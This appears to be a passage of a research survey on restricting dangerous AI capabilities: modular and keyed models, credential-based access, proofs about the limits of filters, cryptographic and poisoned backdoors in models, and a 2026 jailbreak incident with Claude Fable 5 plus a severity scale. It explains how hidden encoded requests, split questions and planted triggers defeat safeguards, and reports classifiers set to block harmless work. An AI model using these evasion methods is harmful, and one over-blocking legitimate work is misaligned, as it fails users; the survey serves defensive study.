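| Capability-gated model | The provider's server applies settings chosen for each user | 1.7 billion weights | Only the provider |

#### GRAM

A developer could train a separate model on differently filtered data for each group of users, but every model would need its own expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get many versions of a model from one run. AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic.

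GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for every restricted subject. If h is the input to a layer's main processing block, E<sub>0</sub> is that block and E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>4</sub> are four modules, the output is

h<sub>out</sub> = E<sub>0</sub>(h) + m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h) + m<sub>3</sub>E<sub>3</sub>(h) + m<sub>4</sub>E<sub>4</sub>(h)

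Each m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. Four modules give 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible versions of the model.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. Ordinary text trains the general weights. For a batch on virology, the model predicts the text using both the general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module, but updates the general weights only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but more knowledge of the subject remains in the model after the provider removes the module.

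The team used a compute ratio to measure how much capability remained. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. If a test model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. A ratio of zero is unrealistic, because general knowledge of English helps a model predict a virology paper.

On children's stories, a model with 26 million weights scored 0.95 on topics left switched on, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic it was meant to forget, the model scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65.

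The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. They used separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. GRAM performed close to five models trained separately on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost, and took about a fifth as much computation to train. Switching on several modules did not reduce performance. A simpler method, which added small trained components to a finished general model, did about as well with one component but usually got worse when the team combined several.

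GRAM was also less sensitive to missing labels, which matters when a developer has to sort a huge collection of web text. When only half the data had labels, GRAM's average ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60, while filtering and the simpler method both scored 0.85. Those two methods had to treat unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text. In GRAM, the virology module had already begun to specialise, and Roland and colleagues think it absorbed much of the knowledge in the unlabelled papers.

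The gap between models with and without a subject grew as the team increased the model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Resistance to fine-tuning seemed to grow too, but the attack used about half a million tokens at every size. Because that is a smaller share of a larger model's training data, the trend may partly reflect a relatively weaker attack. O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as much text. The team also ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's result for virology at 5 billion weights did not fit the trend.

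According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never use it. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could complete real tasks. The experiments also left out the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training might spread restricted knowledge into the general weights or strengthen the separation between them.

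#### Tiered models

El Feghali and colleagues designed tiered models for developers who publish their weights. A secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights. A developer can't add this key to a model that was trained normally, because rearranging the weights destroys what the model has learned. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from public text in both arrangements, but the movable weights learn only from the keyed one. The public version therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the team freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on private material with the key applied. To keep the public version from changing, they minimise

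L = L<sub>private</sub> + β · KL(public version before ‖ public version now)

L<sub>private</sub> is the error on the private material, KL measures how far the public version's predictions have drifted, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

The team trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens of text, while the public version neither improved in Spanish nor got worse in English. In a separate experiment, the keyed version learned to follow instructions and won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public version. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and recalled none of them without it. It could also support three levels of access, each with another language.

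This separation required fairly little extra training. Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step added about 5% to the computation, and the public version needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. The key for the larger model is only about 13 kilobytes, so a developer could send it to an approved user far more easily than a second set of weights.

El Feghali and colleagues then tried to recover the biographies without the full key. They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, but it recalled none of the others. A random part of the key was almost useless unless it made up more than 90% of the whole. But the second stage of training left traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves, though not where it moves them. The team did not prove that the method is secure or test attacks that search for the arrangement in a structured way.

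The biography test is a good check on whether secret facts leak, because nobody could learn invented facts from another source. Dangerous skills may be different because they can be learned elsewhere. A person without the key could still try to teach the public version Spanish from Spanish text, and an attacker with suitable papers could try to teach it virology. The lock protects what the developer put into the private version, but does not stop others from adding a similar ability to the public one.

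#### Capability-gated models

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to give each user different abilities by limiting parts of a single model. They replaced selected weight matrices W with a product of two smaller ones, W ≈ BA, and trained the model to keep working when it used only the first r components of that product. Lowering r reduces the computations the model can use. With 84 such matrices and ten possible values of r for each, one model has 10<sup>84</sup> possible settings.

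A search program looked for settings that would lower scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity while preserving scores in other subjects. The team tested the method on two models with 1.7 billion weights each and reported the most detailed results for Qwen3-1.7B. They used half the questions for the search and kept the other half for a single final test.

In the final test, the reduction in hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge was at most half as large as during the search, and the model also lost knowledge of harmless related subjects, which had not happened during the search. For cybersecurity, no setting that reduced hazardous knowledge during the search stayed within the team's limit of a 10% rise in perplexity on ordinary text. The closest setting raised perplexity by 12% and did not reduce hazardous knowledge on the final questions.

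Combining restrictions made the model get more harmless questions wrong. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a harmless question 3 points above the wrong one, and that a biology restriction and a chemistry restriction each reduce that margin by 2. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, with a margin of 1, but under both the margin falls to −1 and it answers incorrectly. In one test, combining restrictions lost 3 of the 92 answers that the model had got right under each restriction separately. The model usually also became slightly weaker in the hazardous subjects, so the protection remained in place.

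The team also tested whether the settings only stopped the model from stating what it knew. Probes trained to read answers from the activations became less accurate, as did the model's own answers. This suggests that the settings reduced the knowledge itself, though the probes could still read some of it. All of these results apply only when users are limited to sending prompts, because anyone with the weights could restore the full settings.

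### Access by credential

Companies already control access more simply, by changing the safeguards around a model for particular accounts. OpenAI does this for vetted users of GPT-5.6. El Feghali and colleagues cite two 2026 programmes, OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, as examples of developers reserving some capabilities for authorised users.

Vanagas and colleagues point out that these arrangements either leave the ability in the model and vary the filters, or require a separate model. In the first case, an unapproved user may still reach a restricted ability with a jailbreak. If the provider had switched off a GRAM module for that user, the jailbreak could reach much less.

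*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for checking users' credentials because safeguards usually judge a user's purpose from the conversation, where the user can lie about it. An attacker can also split a harmful project into ordinary technical questions that a developer can't block without also blocking honest researchers. A confirmed affiliation with a laboratory comes from outside the conversation and is harder to fake.

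Wybitul proposes classifying each answer by subject and checking whether the user may receive it. Most subjects would need no check. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, an outside company would verify the user's work email address and ask an authorised person at their institution to confirm the affiliation.

The response would depend on the user's credentials and the classifier's confidence.

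- If the answer clearly belongs to a restricted subject and the user is unverified, the system refuses and explains which check the user needs to pass.
- If the classification is uncertain, the system answers but keeps a more detailed record for later review.
- If the user is verified, the system answers and keeps an ordinary record.

The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. Wybitul also suggests training small expert modules, much like GRAM's, that switch on when the model needs restricted knowledge. Their activation would serve as the classifier, and the system could stop the answer if the user lacked permission. He presents this as a theoretical design and did not test it.

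### How access control can fail

A thief who takes over an approved account can use whatever its owner could. Providers can limit the damage by giving each account access only to the subjects its owner needs, so that a stolen virology login doesn't also open cybersecurity. They can also watch for unusual use and close the account. A tiered model is much harder to protect after its key is stolen, because the key is a small file that is easy to copy, and the developer can't make it stop working on weights that people have already downloaded.

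An approved user may also have bad intentions, or develop them later. An identity check cannot rule this out, but it means the provider knows whom to investigate and the user has more to lose. The provider could limit what one dishonest researcher can do by keeping records and refusing the most harmful requests from everyone. Several users could still pool their answers. Two employees with access to different subjects, for example, may together have more than the provider meant to give either of them. Vanagas and colleagues therefore argue that a provider should judge security by what a whole group can obtain.

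Dangerous knowledge can be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Anthropic calls this an open problem for both filtering and GRAM. The filtered biology models show that a developer can remove some specialised facts without measurably harming performance in other subjects. Cybersecurity may be harder because finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as fixing it, and Vanagas and colleagues found no acceptable setting for cybersecurity. Where separation fails, a developer can leave the ability in the model and restrict access with credentials and filters, but a jailbreak could still reach it.

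Requiring credentials can shut out people with good reasons to use a model. Independent security researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may find the checks harder to pass than a famous university does. Wybitul concedes that his system would create unequal access, privacy concerns and friction when the classifier wrongly flags ordinary work. He would publish the requirements in advance and leave most requests free of checks. These measures would help people who can obtain credentials, but his rule about institutions would still exclude people without an institution. A provider could offer them another route, such as references from known researchers. Refusing everyone would be simpler, but it would deny the knowledge to people a credential system would serve.

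An attacker who holds the full weights can ignore logins and filters, so a company that keeps its model closed has to protect the weights from theft. A company that publishes the weights can first filter the training data or delete the restricted modules. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could make a missing subject hard to restore. The attacker would need suitable training material and some skill, though for a simpler task, the right document in the prompt might be enough.

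## Can any safeguard be proved to stop every key?

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in a model needs safeguards that work against keys nobody has found yet. Testing cannot show that a safeguard does this, but a mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible prompt. Most proofs published so far show that a particular kind of safeguard cannot be perfect. Each rests on assumptions about the model, the safeguard and the attacker that a real system may not meet.

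### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many systems check prompts with a small, fast filter to save computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for at least one language model, harmful prompts can be written so that no filter running much faster than the model can tell them from innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that the filter's designers can query the model but that the filter cannot see the model's internals. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In one version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, and the solver has to find the remainder when n divides

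r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup>

Without p and q, the solver has to start with r and square t times in a row. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and the exponent is 1,024. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker divides 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. When n and t are very large, the solver needs a long time, but the maker still finishes quickly.

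In the proof, the puzzle's solution unlocks a harmful request hidden in text that looks like any other prompt to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it and read the request, but the filter doesn't.

Ball and colleagues designed this model to solve such puzzles and follow the instructions it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows only that there are some models a fast external filter cannot protect. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

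The result extends to filters with far more computing time than the model, which still cannot recognise the harmful prompts if the model shares a secret key with its attackers. A filter that rewrites prompts can also fail if the hidden request survives the rewriting. For filters that check answers, the proof applies only where nobody can efficiently recognise harm from the text itself. This might be true of a complex business plan with unforeseen effects, but not of weapon instructions that an expert would recognise.

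The team concludes that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. The theorem does not cover the activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's probe, because they read the protected model's internal state, but this doesn't show that they are sufficient. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that filtered systems "can never be completely safe", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

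### Permitted answers that combine

Suppose an assistant must keep the venue of a surprise party secret but may answer ordinary questions about the town's 64 restaurants. A guest knows the date, the number of people invited and the hosts' tastes, and asks which restaurants open on Sundays, which seat 40, which serve vegetarian food, and so on. If each answer halves the list, six answers leave one restaurant, because 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, even though no single answer reveals the venue.

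*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges a language model's answers one at a time cannot stop a user from combining permitted answers into something the developer forbids, unless it also blocks harmless answers. Suppose the filter permits each of the answers e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>, and the user knows a way S of combining them. The result S(e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>) may be forbidden, but the filter gives each answer the same verdict whether or not the user already has the others.

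The argument holds only if the user can ask for the pieces separately and combine them. The guest could not have found the venue without knowing the date and the size of the party. Someone who can divide a dangerous project into innocent questions and assemble the results may need less help, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might also supply the plan. A safeguard that reviews a user's whole history could detect the pattern, as the assistant could if it remembered its earlier answers. It would still miss a group of guests who each asked one question and compared notes. Restricting the model to a list of approved answers could close the gap, but would make the model much less useful.

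Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a filter must permit everything or nothing if three conditions hold: the model can apply any encoding, the filter has no information about which encodings the reader can decode, and an encoded message counts as forbidden whenever the original does. Real models make mistakes with complicated encodings, so they only partly meet the first condition.

### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

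No filter can apply certain rules about outputs without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a condition for perfect filtering of a model that can produce any finite text. A filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm.

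For many rules about what programs do, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program complies. Suppose a rule forbids any program that would ever delete a file. For any calculation, we can write a program that runs it and deletes a file if it finishes. We could then use a perfect filter to determine whether any given calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Every filter for this rule therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks all the forbidden programs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails for AI agents and adds that no finite blocklist can cover every dangerous program. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on guardrails from a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

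Infinitely many mistakes may matter little in practice, because they could all occur on texts that no user will ever see. A real model also has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many texts. For any fixed list of forbidden texts, a perfect filter therefore exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no perfect filter exists even for outputs of limited length, because what their rule forbids depends on what each reader can decode.

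Amer and colleagues also point out that a low average error rate gives little protection against people who search for the errors. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden answer with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α · σ · λ

If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 2% of those attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20 per use. The formula does not include the filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

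### Making a rare behaviour likely again

Refusal training makes some behaviour rare. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make it common again. They treat the model's text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)P<sub>+</sub>

P<sub>−</sub> behaves in the unwanted way, P<sub>+</sub> behaves well, and α is the unwanted component's share before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares, because it is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. By Bayes' rule, the unwanted component's share after a prompt s is

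α<sub>s</sub> = αP<sub>−</sub>(s) / [αP<sub>−</sub>(s) + (1 − α)P<sub>+</sub>(s)]

For example, suppose a developer has trained a model to be cheerful, and its grumpy component has a share of one in a million. Suppose also that each grumpy sentence in a prompt is ten times as likely under the grumpy component as under the cheerful one.

| Grumpy sentences in the prompt | Share of the grumpy component |
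|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 99% |

If more training made the grumpy component a thousand times rarer, the user would need only three more sentences to get the same result. In general, Wolf and colleagues guarantee that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly the average sentence distinguishes the components, and ε is how close the model's behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, must come to the unwanted component's. In the example β = log 10, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 7.6, which rounds up to eight sentences.

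Training still helps, because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-behaved model misbehave, and a developer can limit prompt length. In a conversation, the model's own cheerful replies count as evidence against the grumpy component, so the user has to write more. A standing instruction to be cheerful also raises the number of sentences needed, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

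The theorem requires the unwanted component to stay unwanted after every prompt, and each additional sentence to provide more evidence for that component. Such components are hard to extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2, a 13-billion-weight chat model, to be disagreeable and used it in place of P<sub>−</sub>. They estimated that about three sentences in its style would turn the original model disagreeable, which was close to what they observed. This supports the mechanism for a simple attitude in an old model, but real models may not divide neatly into two parts.

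If α is exactly zero, no prompt can raise it, so removing a behaviour avoids the problem, while suppressing it does not. The theorem applies only if the model has a component that produces the behaviour reliably, and a model whose training data left out virology may have no such component for that subject. A small positive probability of a particular answer is not enough, because a language model usually gives some tiny probability to every text, including a correct answer that it could produce only by luck.

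Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for signs of such a limit in current models in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that training which only rescales probabilities leaves every harmful output possible. As they gave filters more computing time, the measured rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. The evidence is weak, because they used a keyword rule to identify harmful answers, and a finite test cannot show that the rate would never reach zero.

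### Locks that testing cannot find

Testers could often recover a password-locked model's hidden skill without the password, but cryptography allows much stronger locks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. Using a secret key, the company can work out a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that will make the model approve it.

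One way to build this backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which its answer differs from the unaltered version's, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the altered applications doesn't help the tester make new ones. For comparison, a billion guesses a second for a year would have about one chance in 10<sup>22</sup> of finding a random 128-bit secret.

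The signature proof does not cover testers who can inspect the model's weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that withstands a tester with the complete weights and training data. The dishonest company trains the model exactly as agreed but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers to hide the backdoor. To tell these numbers from random ones, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer, but not large language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) instead wrote the rule that recognises the key directly into a model's weights.

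If these assumptions hold, an outside auditor who doesn't trust whoever trained the model may be unable to rule out a planted key. The results concern deliberate sabotage, so they don't imply that ordinary training hides capabilities this well.

#### Backdoors planted through training examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common way of planting backdoors cannot produce such a strong lock. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, paired with the behaviour it should cause. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

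Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule mathematically hard to learn.

The defender needs access to the weights and a representative set of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Testers of a password-locked model usually lack such a set because they don't know the password. Kaneko's result also does not cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the starting numbers or by editing the weights.

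Developers can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to inputs, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A client could also require proof that the company ran the agreed training with fair random numbers. Further training is less dependable, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

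### What positive proofs can guarantee

Positive proofs exist for narrower claims than "no key works". In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The system picks a model at random, takes an answer from it, and asks how likely each model was to give that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

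(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it declines to answer. The table shows two possible answers from three models, with s = 2.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 4% | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| Answer that only model C favours | 0.01% | 0.01% | 5.98% | 0.5% |

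For every prompt, and for any definition of "unsafe", the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000. The method doesn't require inspecting the answers, so it also works against harm that inspection would miss.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many. Even harmless language models may rarely favour the same long answers, and the system then often declines to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) makes the same criticism and reports that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes a variant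 that identifies unsafe models while running.

A system with one narrow purpose allows a different guarantee. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model L with a small guide model G that has trained only on text about the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2<sup>kN</sup> · G(y)

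where N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the test is. If the system makes up to T attempts, the chance that it gives answer y is at most T · 2<sup>kN</sup> · G(y). The guide never sees the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit.

Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, the guide gives each one a probability of 1%, k = 2 and T = 5. The limit is 5 × 2<sup>40</sup> × 10<sup>−40</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. If the guide gave each token a probability of 50%, as it might for an on-topic answer, the limit would exceed 1 and restrict nothing.

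The limit applies to each answer separately. An off-topic request may have a huge number of acceptable answers, so their combined probability could be much higher than the limit. Emde and colleagues describe a service that gets ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate a particular kind of off-topic answer once a year, which requires a limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. They can check the limit only on a sample of off-topic answers. The method suits a customer-service bot better than a general assistant, and it doesn't stop harmful answers on the permitted subject.

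For AI agents, Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. For example, the monitor can block an email when a program tries to send it, whereas no filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever send one. Such a ban does not prevent harm caused by the contents of a permitted email.

### Worst cases and real attackers

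To prove that a safeguard can't stop every key, it is enough to show that one key would get through, however hard that key is to find. Real safeguards fail more easily than that, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The theorems are no reason to think the weaknesses AISI found are permanent, so developers can't use the proofs to excuse the failures that testers find today.

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that security has never required attacks to be impossible. Banks use safes that a thief could open with enough time, because guards are likely to arrive first. Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theorems and recommend access controls and monitoring of users. In a simple model, an attack is worth trying only if

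p · V > c + d · F

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost, d is the chance of getting caught and F is the loss if that happens. Suppose a bypass is worth $5,000 and works half the time, so the expected gain is $2,500. An attack that costs $100 pays if nobody is watching. It stops paying if the cost rises to $14,000, or if the attacker has a 30% chance of getting caught and losing $10,000. Neither change makes the attack impossible.

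FAR.AI's estimates, from $58 to more than $14,000 per universal jailbreak, suggest that developers can make jailbreaks much more expensive. But one buyer can share a jailbreak with others, and $14,000 split among 1,000 users is only $14 each. Fast detection and repair therefore matter as much as the original cost, because they shorten the time a shared jailbreak works. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, presents a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. It recommends that organisations keep monitoring and updating their safeguards instead of treating security as a task they finish before release. The proof still applies after each update, because the guardrails are fixed until the next one, but attackers have to keep searching.

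Making keys harder to find works less well against a state or group that places an extremely high value on success. A single successful attack could also be catastrophic when the restricted ability concerns biological weapons, so even a low success rate may be too high. And if someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot detect their attempts to find a key.

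## What happened when a bypass was reported in a released model?

Attackers keep finding new keys, so developers have to judge how serious each one is and how quickly to respond. No agreed way to do this existed in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its users for nearly three weeks.

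### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
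| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

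Reports differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks, while Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives three. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* gives 18 days, the time from the order to its withdrawal. Users regained access on 1 July, after 19 days.

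### The dispute over how serious it was

The government cited national security. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted because Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

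Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users, so even a small failure could be a warning of a larger one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June without details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model for routine code repairs, and the model had found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic objected that applying this standard generally would stop nearly all new model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

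By 30 June Anthropic had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The 12 June statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write such code, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons and for the descriptions of the method and the government's evidence. It published no prompts or success rates for the comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other models had to search for the flaws or had help finding them. Even if the comparisons were fair, they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Someone else might have used the same technique to find flaws that weaker models would miss.

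Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

Independent commentators mostly criticised the process. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was "minor" at most and called the government's response outsized, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. CNAS treated the bypass's severity as unresolved and blamed the crisis on the lack of a standing procedure. When the model returned, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic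 to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* objected that there was no set process for such approvals.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

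An attacker who keeps trying may still get through. Account monitoring might catch them first, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it gives little information about variations.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had named Opus 4.8 among the models that could find the same flaws, so the repair may not stop a user from finding them. But the repair does keep the request from the more capable model, which might have found more serious flaws.

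The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. Anthropic had deliberately set the original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only those requests.

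After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should also block high-risk work, such as breaking into systems and developing exploits, although security professionals do it legitimately. Low-risk work includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and Fable 5 blocks a large share of it as part of the safety margin. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and security maintenance.

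If the comparisons with other models were fair, finding the flaws described in Amazon's report was low-risk work. The exploit code is harder to classify. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, yet it lists exploit development as high-risk. Defenders also write simple demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, so the classification depends on how close the code came to a usable attack.

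Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but they tested it in July, after the repair, so their tests cannot show how the original safeguards would have performed.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

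- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the range of targets and types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
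- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might do this if there is no quick repair, or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

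Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

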